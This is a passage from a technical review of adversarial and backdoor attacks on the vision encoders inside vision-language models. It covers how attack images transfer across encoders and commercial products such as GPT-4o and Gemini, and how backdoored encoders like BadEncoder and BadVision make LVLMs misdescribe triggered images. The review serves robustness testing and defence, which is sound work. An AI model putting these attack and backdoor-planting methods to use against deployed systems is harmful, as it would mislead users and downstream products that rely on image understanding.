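Images made against LLaVA itself lowered its score to 3.1, while images made against OpenFlamingo lowered it only to 25.5, so part of each attack was evidently specific to the product it was made on. VEAttack, which uses no language model, lowered LLaVA's score to 7.1 at the same budget. For testing several products that share an encoder, images made against the encoder alone therefore look like a better choice than images made against another product, though this comparison is between two separate studies.

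### More than 20 products and four tasks

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest test of CLIP's influence. It introduced Patch Representation Misalignment, an attack that also lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered tokens. The attack does this in every layer of the encoder and includes the class token. Hu, Gu and colleagues set ε at 8/255, ran 250 steps and resized the image at random during the search, which made the attack work much better. They then tested the images on eleven segmentation models, six object detectors, three captioning models and two question-answering models.

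Segmentation models label every pixel of an image with the kind of thing it belongs to. The usual score, mIoU, divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averages the result over all classes. The mIoU of one model, SAN, fell from 54.07 to 6.13, a loss of 89%. LLaVA's accuracy on visual questions fell only 30%, from 54.1 to 37.6.

The gap between SAN's segmentation results and LLaVA's question-answering results comes partly from a mismatch between encoders. Hu and colleagues made the adversarial images with CLIP ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture as SAN's encoder, whereas LLaVA uses the larger ViT-L/14. A version of SAN built on ViT-L allows a fairer comparison, and its score still fell by 75%, from 57.70 to 14.37. The task therefore probably explains more of the gap than the mismatch does. LLaVA's own results support this, since its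 captioning score fell by 47% under the same attack, from 106.9 to 57.0.

Results from the object detectors suggest that products are more vulnerable where they depend more on what CLIP has learned. Each detector had learned some kinds of object during its own training and had to recognize others from CLIP's general knowledge. Under the strongest attack, the detectors kept on average 29% of their score on unaltered images for the kinds they had trained on, and 14% for the others.

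Products of different types also made similar mistakes. For example, most of them reported a person in one altered photograph that showed nobody. This agreement would be unlikely if each product had failed for separate reasons.

As a control, Hu and colleagues also repeated the attack with encoders of the same architecture that had learned to classify images without captions. The resulting images transferred much less well, so CLIP's training matters, not just its architecture. But the study can't show that products need to contain identical weights for the attack to transfer. Images made with ConvNeXt-L, a CLIP encoder of quite different design, hurt all six detectors slightly more than those made with ViT-B/16 did. Some of the shared weakness may come from the way all CLIP encoders learn.

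### An encoder-only test on newer models

The developers of the 2024 products have since changed both encoders and training methods. In August 2026, in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta ran an encoder-only attack on four later LVLMs: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. They used 1,000 photographs and 50 steps per image, and measured the change in the encoder's output by squared error. Each LVLM wrote one-sentence descriptions of the clean and altered versions of each photograph, and another language model judged whether the two descriptions differed in meaning.

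The smallest budget tested was ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, roughly three times the one in the VEAttack table. At that budget the attack changed the description in 93.0% of cases for Phi-3.5-Vision, 93.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 99.8% for each of the other two. The Qwen result is the most informative because it shows that the weakness isn't limited to CLIP. Qwen's developers trained that encoder from scratch.

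Forcing a particular description was much harder. Zini and colleagues paired each photograph with another chosen at random and tried to alter the first so that its encoding matched the second's. A product might then describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. At the same budget, this worked in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. A tester needs to decide which kind of failure matters. An attacker who wants a moderation filter to miss an image may only need it to misread the image, whereas someone spreading a false caption needs a particular misreading.

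Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. The 2% figure is weak support for that, because untargeted attacks succeeded 93% of the time on the same product. Schlarmann and colleagues got LLaVA to produce their chosen sentences in all 150 attempts at only 2/255, but they used the whole model's gradients and 10,000 steps per image, and they found that 500 steps worked much less well. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust than LLaVA, or 50 steps through the encoder may be too weak an attack to tell.

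The study shows that the test now takes little computation. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of each product's parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, making an adversarial image using only the encoder took about 100 seconds, while a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. But Zini and colleagues attacked each product through its own encoder and didn't try the images on a second product, so their results show that newer encoders are fragile, but not that several products fail together. They write that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has the same encoder as the version they attacked, so it would be a natural second product to test once a tester has checked that the weights match.

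### How a test can mislead

A product can look partly robust because the attack used to test it was weak. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a LLaVA model that used a standard CLIP encoder, with ε = 8/255 and gradients from the whole model. When the attack tried to steer the model away from one reference answer per question, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 75.46 on clean images to 26.34. A stronger attack used several reference answers, then used higher numerical precision to attack the surviving images again, and reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

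One warning sign of a weak attack is that it does no more damage when its budget grows. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect attack could never do less damage with the larger budget. In the weaker test by Malik and colleagues, accuracy on TextVQA rose slightly, from 6.20 at 4/255 to 6.52 at 8/255, although doubling the budget should have helped the attack. The targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision by Zini and colleagues shows the same pattern more clearly. Its success rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6% when they quadrupled the budget, which suggests that the search had stalled.

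Even a well-run encoder-only attack gives a low estimate of the damage a better-informed attacker could do. VEAttack reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 to 38.4 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues, who used the whole model and the answer to each question, reduced it to 0.0 at the same budget. The difference is probably because an encoder-only attack only corrupts the encoder's description of the image, so the language model's answer can still be right by chance. An attacker who knows the question and has all the weights can steer the model towards a wrong answer.

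Testing on a single task can therefore be very misleading. VEAttack lowered the scores of the same three products, which share one encoder, by about 45% on VQAv2 and about 95% on COCO captions. A tester should include the task the product performs and at least one other, such as captioning, that is hard to do without seeing the image.

Many questions can be answered without the image. A language model asked what colour a banana is will probably say yellow, whatever the patch tokens contain. Hu and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts explain why question answering suffered least in their study. Mei and colleagues measured LLaVA's attention weights, which are only a rough guide to how much a model uses each part of its input. The average weight from output tokens to image tokens was 0.10 during captioning and 0.08 during question answering, while the weight to the user's instruction rose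 from 0.35 to 0.47. These results fit Hu and colleagues' explanation, although the difference for image tokens is small.

POPE has a related problem. It consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. A program that always answered yes would be right half the time and never miss an object, giving it an F1 score of 66.7. OpenFlamingo scored 65.7 on clean images, so there was little sign that it used the images. Its small drop to 59.6 is therefore no evidence that its encoder withstood the attack.

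The remedy is to run each product with a plain grey square in place of the image and record that score too. The tester can then calculate how much of the image's contribution the attack removed:

(clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − grey-square score).

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 40 on VQAv2 with a grey square (the figure is invented). Its clean score was 74.5, so the image would have contributed 34.5 points. The attack lowered the score to 38.4, a loss of 36.1 points, or 105% of that contribution. The attack would therefore have removed everything the image contributed, even though accuracy fell by only 48%. If the clean and grey-square scores are nearly equal, as they might be for OpenFlamingo on POPE, the tester should choose a different task.

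Random noise is a second useful control. The tester changes each pixel by a random amount within the same budget and runs the product again. If the product also fails on the noisy images, it is sensitive to any disturbance of that size, and the result is little evidence of a particular weakness to adversarial examples. The noisy images also help when a language model judges the outputs, as in the study by Zini and colleagues. Two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can mention different details, and the noisy images show how often the judge would count such a difference as a successful attack.

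## Testing whether attacks carry over when the encoder differs

Most of the products that failed in the encoder-only tests contained the same encoder that the attack used. Many other products have a different encoder, a privately retrained one, or one that the vendor won't name. To judge those, a tester needs to know how much of the risk comes from sharing the same weights and how much comes from training encoders in similar ways, usually on captioned images from the web. A product with its own encoder avoids most of the risk if the weights matter most, but it can still fail on attack images made using CLIP if the training matters most.

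Researchers test this by making adversarial images on one encoder and submitting them to products that contain another. Their results range from almost no effect to success on four images out of five. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they made the images and what they counted as a success.

### From CLIP to other encoders

Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack on the ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder and tested the resulting images on five LVLMs. LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B use that encoder. MiniGPT-4 uses the encoder from BLIP-2, mPLUG-Owl2 uses its own, and Qwen-VL, a forerunner of Qwen2.5-VL, uses a much larger CLIP-type encoder.

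Mei and colleagues then repeated the attack on two robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE. Developers train a robust encoder further so that slight changes to an image hardly affect its output. TeCoA and FARE are both variants of CLIP ViT-L/14 trained to withstand perturbations of up to 4/255. The researchers also built versions of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo around these encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs.

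| Product (encoder) | Budget | Clean images | Images made on CLIP | Images made on TeCoA | Images made on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (CLIP) | 8/255 | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B (CLIP) | 8/255 | 79.7 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (TeCoA) | 8/255 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B (TeCoA) | 8/255 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 20.8 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (FARE) | 8/255 | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |
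| OpenFlamingo-9B (FARE) | 8/255 | 74.1 | 78.1 | 22.6 | 36.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (BLIP-2's) | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (its own) | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL (CLIP ViT-bigG) | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 | 102.7 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made using ordinary CLIP lower the score by 97% on LLaVA and 95% on OpenFlamingo, which share its weights. Such images lower it by 43% on MiniGPT-4, 6% on mPLUG-Owl2 and 5% on Qwen-VL, even though the attack was allowed to change each pixel value by twice as much for these three models.

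Adversarial images made on CLIP mostly fail against Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, but both models are vulnerable to attacks on their own encoders. When Mei and colleagues attacked those encoders at the same 16/255, Qwen-VL's score fell to 19.3 and mPLUG-Owl2's to 9.1.

The two smallest falls are probably underestimates, because the 500 attacked images seem to have been slightly easier than the full set. OpenFlamingo with the TeCoA encoder scored about 6% higher on the attacked images than on clean ones. If they were easier for Qwen-VL by the same proportion, its real fall was about 10%, still far below 97%.

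The result for MiniGPT-4 is harder to explain. Its encoder, EVA-CLIP, learned from captions much as CLIP did, and MiniGPT-4's developers kept it frozen. Qwen-VL also uses a CLIP-type encoder, but Mei and colleagues suspect that the developers of large LVLMs adapt their encoders heavily. Freezing might therefore explain the difference, but the encoders also differ in size and training data, and three products are too few to separate these causes.

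### Why robust encoders make better surrogates

Attack images made on FARE do much more damage to products with other encoders than images made on ordinary CLIP do. They lower the score by 91% on MiniGPT-4, 33% on mPLUG-Owl2 and 27% on Qwen-VL. On LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, images made on CLIP are far more harmful, with a score of 3.7 compared with 38.7 for images made on FARE.

Mei and colleagues attribute this to the kind of changes the search has to find. Ordinary CLIP is sensitive to faint, fine-grained noise that suits its particular weights, so the search can succeed with that noise alone. FARE's training has made it insensitive to such noise, so the search has to change what the image appears to show, and other encoders respond to those changes too. As evidence, they tracked the patch tokens over the 100 steps of the attack. Images made on FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, while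 images made on CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

This fits the table, although the token measurements cover only one pair of encoders. An image-search experiment also supports this. Mei and colleagues attacked ALBEF, a vision-language model outside the CLIP family, and counted how often it failed to rank the right caption first. The failure rate rose from 16.6% to 35.4% when they used FARE instead of CLIP as the surrogate and kept the rest of the attack the same.

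In the table, LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 48.6 on images made on FARE but only 25.1 on images made on TeCoA, even though an attacker with the exact encoder should do at least as well as one with a related encoder. Either 100 steps were too few for FARE, or the cosine that the search lowers is an imperfect measure of how much the captions worsen. FARE may therefore be a better surrogate than its column suggests.

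A tester who is unsure which encoder a product uses should make one set of attack images using the most likely ordinary encoder and another using a robust one. If only the second set works, the product probably doesn't contain that ordinary encoder in its published form.

### Attacks that don't carry back to CLIP

In an appendix, Mei and colleagues tested the reverse direction by using the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 to attack 1,000 COCO photographs, again at 16/255. The attacks had no measurable effect on LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. LLaVA scored 119.4 on the images made with Qwen-VL's encoder and 114.5 on those made with mPLUG-Owl2's, compared with 115.5 on clean images. OpenFlamingo scored 86.0 and 84.5, both above its clean score of 79.7.

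Mei and colleagues suggest that large LVLMs develop specialized encoders, so an image change that strongly affects one has little effect on another. They plotted patch tokens from the encoders of LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL in two dimensions and found three separate clusters. The plot is weak evidence because separately trained encoders have no common coordinate system, so their tokens could form separate clusters even if the encoders treated exactly the same pairs of images as similar. The explanation given for ordinary CLIP may be enough here too, since neither Qwen-VL's encoder nor mPLUG-Owl2's had robust training, and the search could succeed with noise that works on only one of them.

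### A later attack with higher success rates

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports much more transfer between different encoders. Its starting point is that encoders and LVLMs rely on different parts of the same image. The researchers compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14 with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA. The area shared by the two sets, divided by the total area they covered, was 0.112. Two random sets of the same size would score about 0.111, so CLIP's map of important patches was no better than chance at locating the patches LLaVA used, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. A map of the patches most relevant to a written caption did better, at 0.223.

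The attack concentrates its changes on whatever a caption would mention. GPT-4o first describes the image in a short sentence, and a CLIP-based tool locates the patches that match the sentence. The search then moves the image's vector away from the sentence's vector and the image's tokens away from their original values, giving extra weight to the patches that match each noun. In a photograph of a dog on grass, most of the change goes to the dog.

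With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded on 55.4% of the captions from LLaVA, 41.2% from InternVL3, 39.0% from Qwen2.5-VL and 33.2% from Kimi-VL. It did poorly on commercial models, succeeding on 16.6% of the captions from GPT-4o and 12.4% from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers then used three CLIP encoders at once and randomly varied the image during the search. The success rate rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was no more resistant than GPT-4o, but the study didn't cover models released later in 2026. The results show that keeping the encoder secret gave little protection. They don't show whether the attack exploited shared weights or similar training, because OpenAI and Google haven't said which encoders these products contain.

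### Why the two studies can't be compared directly

Comparing Qwen-VL's 5% fall with Qwen2.5-VL's 39.0% doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, because the models have different encoders and the tests used different attacks, photograph collections and perturbation budgets. *Grounding-Driven Attack* gives its budget as 8/255, but its method treats that as an average over the image. With the default settings, every pixel value may change by 1.6/255, and the rest of the budget goes to the patches that match the caption. If those patches covered a quarter of the image and shared the rest evenly, each of their pixel values could change by about 27/255, well above the 16/255 that Mei and colleagues allowed.

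The two studies differ most in how they measure damage. CIDEr compares a caption with the ones people wrote and gives partial credit for similar wording. *Grounding-Driven Attack* used another LVLM to judge whether the caption could reasonably describe the original photograph, and counted each "no" as a successful attack. A 5% fall in CIDEr could mean that a few captions became nonsense or that many became slightly worse, but the judge would reliably reject only the nonsense.

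The judge seems fairly consistent. The researchers gave 100 examples to four models. Each pair of models agreed on 84% to 98% of the examples, and all four agreed on 82. That rules out a verdict peculiar to one model, but the four could share a bias, and the researchers didn't check them against human judgments on a large scale.

More seriously, the paper gives no captioning failure rate for unaltered images. LVLMs sometimes describe ordinary photographs wrongly, and the judge would count those errors as successful attacks. The weakest attack in the study was counted as successful on 13.4% of InternVL3's captions, so the failure rate without any attack could be that high.

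The study's question-answering results do include such a baseline. Accounting for it makes Kimi-VL look more vulnerable than LLaVA on questions about writing in images, even though the attack's success rate was higher on LLaVA (64.2%) than on Kimi-VL (56.2%). With unaltered images, LLaVA already failed on 51.2% of these questions and Kimi-VL on only 8.0%. If the attack made no wrong answers right, it spoiled about 27% of LLaVA's correct answers and 52% of Kimi-VL's. The same calculation gives 29% for GPT-4o, with only one surrogate.

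Attacks with similar success rates can also differ in severity. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each caption matched the original photograph. The average score fell from 0.319 to 0.190 for OpenFlamingo, where the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, but only from 0.315 to 0.297 for LLaVA. Many of LLaVA's failed captions probably still described the right scene but got an important detail wrong.

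### Same weights or similar training

Changing only the surrogate while keeping the product fixed separates the two causes most cleanly. *Grounding-Driven Attack* includes such a test on LLaVA. One surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/16, had the same kind of training as LLaVA's encoder but has different weights and larger patches. Of the other two, only SigLIP was trained on captions; DINOv2 was trained without them. The table also includes results for Attack-Bard, an older method that uses only the surrogate's image features.

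| Surrogate | Grounding-Driven Attack | Attack-Bard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 38.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 21.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | 16.4% |

The newer attack lost about 20 points when another caption-trained encoder replaced the matching one, and another 15 to 17 when DINOv2 replaced that encoder. Shared weights and similar training therefore contributed about equally to this attack. The comparison may be unfair to DINOv2, which has no text encoder for the caption-based parts of the attack. Attack-Bard doesn't have that problem, and it lost more points in the first replacement (14 to 17) than in the second (5 to 8). Both sets of results agree with the control in the study by Hu and colleagues, which also used encoders trained without captions.

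Even the "matching" encoder may not have matched exactly. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14. If the surrogate was the 224-pixel version, the 55.4% measures transfer between two closely related encoders, and the attack would have worked better with an exact match. This could also help explain why the attack affected OpenFlamingo so much more.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested more combinations in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 classifiers to recognize faked pictures of faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday objects or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They used each detector to make adversarial versions of 2,000 fakes, at 8/255, and tried them on all the others. To isolate one factor, they compared pairs of detectors that were alike in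 the other relevant respects.

Which similarities between detectors mattered most depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, sharing an architecture mattered most and raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. The other attack was designed to find image changes that still work after slight rotation, shifting, resizing and added noise. For that attack, sharing the kind of pretraining added 21 points and sharing training images added 19. Perhaps changes that survive such treatment depend less on the details of one network. None of the 60 detectors was an LVLM or used CLIP, so these figures may not apply to products built on CLIP.

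Mamede and colleagues also show that a tester who tries one surrogate and sees no effect has learned very little about an attacker who can try many. Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack fooled a detector 7% of the time and the other attack 20%. They then counted an image as a success if any version of it fooled the detector, excluding surrogates that had the detector's architecture or all of its training fakes. The average success rate was 64%. This assumes an attacker who can try 60 to 80 versions of each image, so it is an upper limit for someone with one attempt.

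### One pattern for every image

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. It is weaker because it can't exploit the details of a particular image, but the attacker can reuse it without further computation.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) built such patterns from pools of up to 64 public CLIP encoders, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. At each step, the method chose a few encoders, favouring those that the current pattern had fooled least. The pool excluded the encoders of the tested products, so shared weights can't explain the results. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each target lost as the pool grew. The first row averages the results for nine CLIP encoders classifying images, and the other rows show LVLMs captioning COCO photographs.

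| Target | 1 surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine CLIP encoders | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |

A single fixed perturbation made using encoders with different weights cut LLaVA's captioning score by 30%. Mei and colleagues cut it by 97%, with a smaller perturbation budget, by using LLaVA's own encoder and computing a new perturbation for each image. Attacks are much stronger when the encoders share weights, but they can do real damage even when the weights differ.

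The parts of a model after the encoder also affect how much performance it loses under attack. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA-CLIP, but BLIP-2 lost more than twice as much. A larger pool of surrogates doesn't always make the attack stronger. On VizWiz, a set of questions about images, MiniGPT-4 lost 5.7% with one surrogate and 4.0% with 64.

A universal pattern is also a convenient way to test products that do share an encoder. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the encoder where a pattern does most harm. In each layer, the "value" vectors hold the information that passes between patches. A pattern that disturbed these vectors in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers succeeded on 93.6% of classification questions, while one designed to disturb them in every layer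 at once succeeded on 21.8%. The middle layers were also the most vulnerable in InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, though in Qwen2.5-VL the difference was small (96.0%, compared with 88.9%). They also found that one such pattern works across vision-language models with the same encoder, even when their language models differ.

### Why separately trained encoders share weaknesses

One explanation for why attacks carry over is that encoders converge on similar representations as models and datasets grow, because they all model the same world. A change that moves a photograph from "dog" towards "lamp" in one encoder should then have a similar effect in others.

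However, researchers usually measure convergence on ordinary photographs. An adversarial image is a photograph plus a pattern absent from every encoder's training data, and two encoders could agree on every ordinary image but respond quite differently to the pattern. Attacks on Qwen-VL's encoder failed to affect LLaVA, which suggests that this happens.

The evidence fits the more limited claim that encoders share some weaknesses but also have many of their own. An ordinary search on a single encoder tends to find weaknesses specific to that encoder, because nothing steers the search away from them. Robust surrogates are insensitive to many of these specific weaknesses, using a pool of surrogates favors changes that fool several encoders, and randomly varying the image removes changes that work only at one exact size or position. This would explain why these methods all improve transfer, and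 why the same product can look safe in one study and vulnerable in another.

Some of the shared weakness seems to come from the training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues noticed that their patterns often looked like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. When they used encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, the patterns looked like those images instead. Computing the pattern on different photographs made little difference to how well it transferred, which also suggests that the weakness comes from the encoders.

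Architecture also affects whether attacks carry over. In the same study, patterns from older convolutional encoders (ResNets) worked poorly on vision transformers such as ViT-L/14, while patterns from transformers worked on ResNets. One exception is ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional encoder, which Hu and colleagues used with good results against object detectors.

### What retraining does to an inherited attack

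An encoder retrained from a public one falls between an exact copy and an unrelated encoder. Retraining can remove the inherited weakness if it is done for that purpose. TeCoA and FARE are retrained versions of CLIP, and when LLaVA or OpenFlamingo used either one, attack images made on the original CLIP had almost no effect. However, attack images made on one retrained encoder still worked against the other. A vendor that adopts a published robust encoder therefore gains protection against attacks made on ordinary CLIP but becomes exposed to attacks made on the robust encoder.

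Most developers retrain for accuracy, and there is less evidence that attacks carry over in that case. Two papers on attacks and defences for public encoders, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), treat adversarial examples that stay effective after fine-tuning as an assumption about the attacker, not a measured result. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies encoders for electrical recordings of the brain, explains that adaptation may preserve part of the structure the encoder learned in pretraining, so attacks that exploit that structure can still work. *Renofeation* found that an attack on older image classifiers still worked after every layer was retrained.

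How well an attack carries over probably depends on which layers changed. If the middle layers matter as much as Kim and colleagues found, a developer who retrains only the last few will leave the most vulnerable part of the encoder unchanged. The layer-by-layer comparison of weights would show which layers changed.

Kimi-VL would make a good test case, because its encoder descends from SigLIP-SO-400M and both sets of weights are public. *Grounding-Driven Attack* tested images made with CLIP on Kimi-VL and images made with SigLIP on LLaVA, but it did not test images made with SigLIP on Kimi-VL. Its 33.2% success rate on Kimi-VL therefore can't show whether descent from SigLIP makes Kimi-VL easier to attack.

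A tester can run the missing comparison on any product with a known ancestor by making two sets of attack images, one on the ancestor and one on an unrelated encoder of similar size that also learned from captions. Both sets use the same photographs, budget and number of steps. If the product loses 60% of its score on the ancestor's images and 20% on the others, the extra 40 points are a rough estimate of the vulnerability it inherited through the weights. The 20% is what it would probably lose to attacks made on any encoder trained in the same way. If the two losses are about equal, retraining has probably removed the inherited vulnerability, and a third set made on a robust encoder will show how exposed the product still is.

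## How a backdoor planted in an encoder reaches the products built on it

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering an encoder and republishing it, or by poisoning the data used to train one. An altered copy affects only the products whose developers downloaded that copy, and comparing its weights with the original's would reveal the change. Poisoned training data affects the original encoder, so every faithful copy has the backdoor and there is no clean version to compare it with. An attacker can republish an altered CLIP at any time but can no longer poison the data for an encoder that finished training in 2021.

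### Altering a published encoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed that one altered encoder can pass a backdoor to classifiers that other people build on it later. Their attack retrains a clean encoder, f, into a backdoored one, f′, with two goals. An image with the trigger, a white square in one corner, should produce nearly the same output as a reference image, which is an ordinary picture of whatever class the attacker has chosen. Images without the trigger should produce the same output as before. Leaving aside the weights that balance the terms, the retraining maximizes the average of

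s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) + s(f′(r), f(r)) + s(f′(x), f(x)),

where s is cosine similarity, x is an ordinary image, x ⊕ e is the same image with the trigger, and r is the reference image. The first term ties the trigger to the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's own output where it was, so that a classifier will still recognize it. The third protects performance on ordinary images.

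This turns the basic argument for inheritance into a training objective: BadEncoder teaches the encoder to merge every triggered image with the reference.

In one test, Jia and colleagues backdoored an encoder trained on small everyday photographs, then trained a traffic-sign classifier on its output. The classifier assigned 98.6% of signs carrying the attacker's trigger to the attacker's chosen class, compared with 2.8% for a classifier built on the clean encoder. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 82.3%, compared with 81.8% for the clean version. In most of their tests, the backdoor changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed it.

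The attack also worked on OpenAI's CLIP. A traffic-sign classifier trained on the altered CLIP gave the attacker's answer for 99.3% of triggered images. For the kind of classifier that compares an image with written captions and needs no training, the fairest test used ten everyday classes, such as trucks and aeroplanes. The attack succeeded on almost every image there, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. (The caption-based classifier for traffic signs was only 30% accurate to begin with, so its 99.8% attack success rate says little about products that anyone would use.)

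One encoder can hold several backdoors. Jia and colleagues planted three, each with its own trigger and target classification task, and the backdoors succeeded on 93% to 100% of triggered images.

The backdoor's effect on a product still depends on the parts after the encoder. The trigger makes the product respond as it would to a reference image, and the attacker has to guess what that response will be. With one photograph of a truck as the reference image, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. With each of two other truck photographs, it succeeded only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time, because the finished classifier didn't recognize them as trucks. Guessing wrong is fairly easy to avoid, though, since the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time when it used all three photographs together.

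The main condition Jia and colleagues state is that the attack works only on customers who get their encoder from an untrusted source. That source could be a third party who republishes someone else's encoder, or a dishonest original provider. A product whose encoder file matches the hash of OpenAI's release is safe from the third party. Checking hashes or comparing weights doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, because the original encoder already contains the backdoor.

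### From a wrong label to a wrong scene

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a backdoor only has to push the encoder's output into the region that the classifier maps to the attacker's chosen label. An LVLM describes colours, objects and settings, then answers further questions about them, so an attacker has to control far more of the information in the encoder's output to mislead it consistently.

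Liu and Zhang designed BadVision (CVPR 2025) for this purpose. The attacker chooses a target image and retrains the encoder so that its output for any image with the trigger resembles its output for the target. As in BadEncoder, the retraining also aims to keep the output for clean images unchanged. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The retraining used 5,000 images and changed only the encoder, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the projector or the language model.

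The experiments tested LLaVA-1.5, which uses the CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4, which uses the EVA encoder, on 10,000 images from five collections. An attack counted as successful if the caption named the main subject of the target image. The table gives the average success rate over the five collections and the score for captions of clean COCO photographs. In the first row, the encoder is unmodified and the attacker has only a universal perturbation with the same budget.

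| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, success rate | LLaVA-1.5, clean captions (CIDEr) | MiniGPT-4, success rate | MiniGPT-4, clean captions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, original encoder | 25% | 91.2 | 2% | 74.0 |
| BadEncoder | 2% | 3.5 | 99% | 69.0 |
| BadVision | 100% | 86.6 | 99% | 70.0 |

The first row shows how much the planted backdoor adds. When the image carried a pattern of the same strength, an untampered LLaVA gave the attacker's description a quarter of the time, and an untampered MiniGPT-4 almost never did. With the altered encoder, the pattern nearly always worked. In one published example, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus at a stop as a painting of the Mona Lisa in a museum.

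BadEncoder scored only 2% on LLaVA, despite its success on CLIP classifiers. The caption score shows that the attack had damaged the encoder so badly that LLaVA could no longer describe ordinary photographs either, which a developer would notice at once. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, which is smaller than EVA, couldn't learn the backdoor while keeping its normal abilities. Alternatively, they may have tuned the older attack less carefully than their own. Either way, a backdoor that works on classifiers won't necessarily work on an LVLM that contains the same encoder.

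BadVision also lowered LLaVA's performance on clean inputs. Liu and Zhang report an average drop of 1.4 points over eight benchmarks, although the scores they list give a drop of about 1.8. Nearly all of the drop was in captioning, where three scores fell by 5% to 7%. Accuracy on questions fell by 0.6 points or less. A developer who had never run the clean encoder would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

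The false description also affects answers to questions about the image. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, LLaVA's F1 score fell from about 85 to 1.2 when the images had the trigger. It must have answered "no" for almost every object that was present, as one would expect if the patch tokens represented a different picture. In a driving example, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered that a car had to slow down for a red light. With the trigger added, it answered that the car could keep its speed because the road was clear.

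That example used the larger LLaVA, the 13B version. Liu and Zhang planted the backdoor only once, and it succeeded in 100% of tests on both the 7B and the 13B version. The two versions share an encoder but have different language models, so this is direct evidence of inheritance, though only within one family of products. Liu and Zhang also tried an untargeted backdoor, which spoils the encoder's output whenever the trigger appears. LLaVA's COCO caption score then fell from 91.2 to 2.4 on triggered images, while its score on clean images rose slightly.

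Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, offer an explanation for why the real content of a triggered image has so little influence. They mapped the attention inside backdoored encoders and found that nearly all of it went to the trigger, whether the trigger was a small patch or a pattern spread over the whole image.

The trigger has to reach the encoder intact. Liu and Zhang concede that their faint pattern may be destroyed by the processing images undergo as they spread online, and they leave that problem unsolved. An attacker who uploads a triggered image straight to a product avoids some of this processing, but the product still resizes and crops the image. The 100% figure comes from standard inputs, so it is best read as an upper limit.

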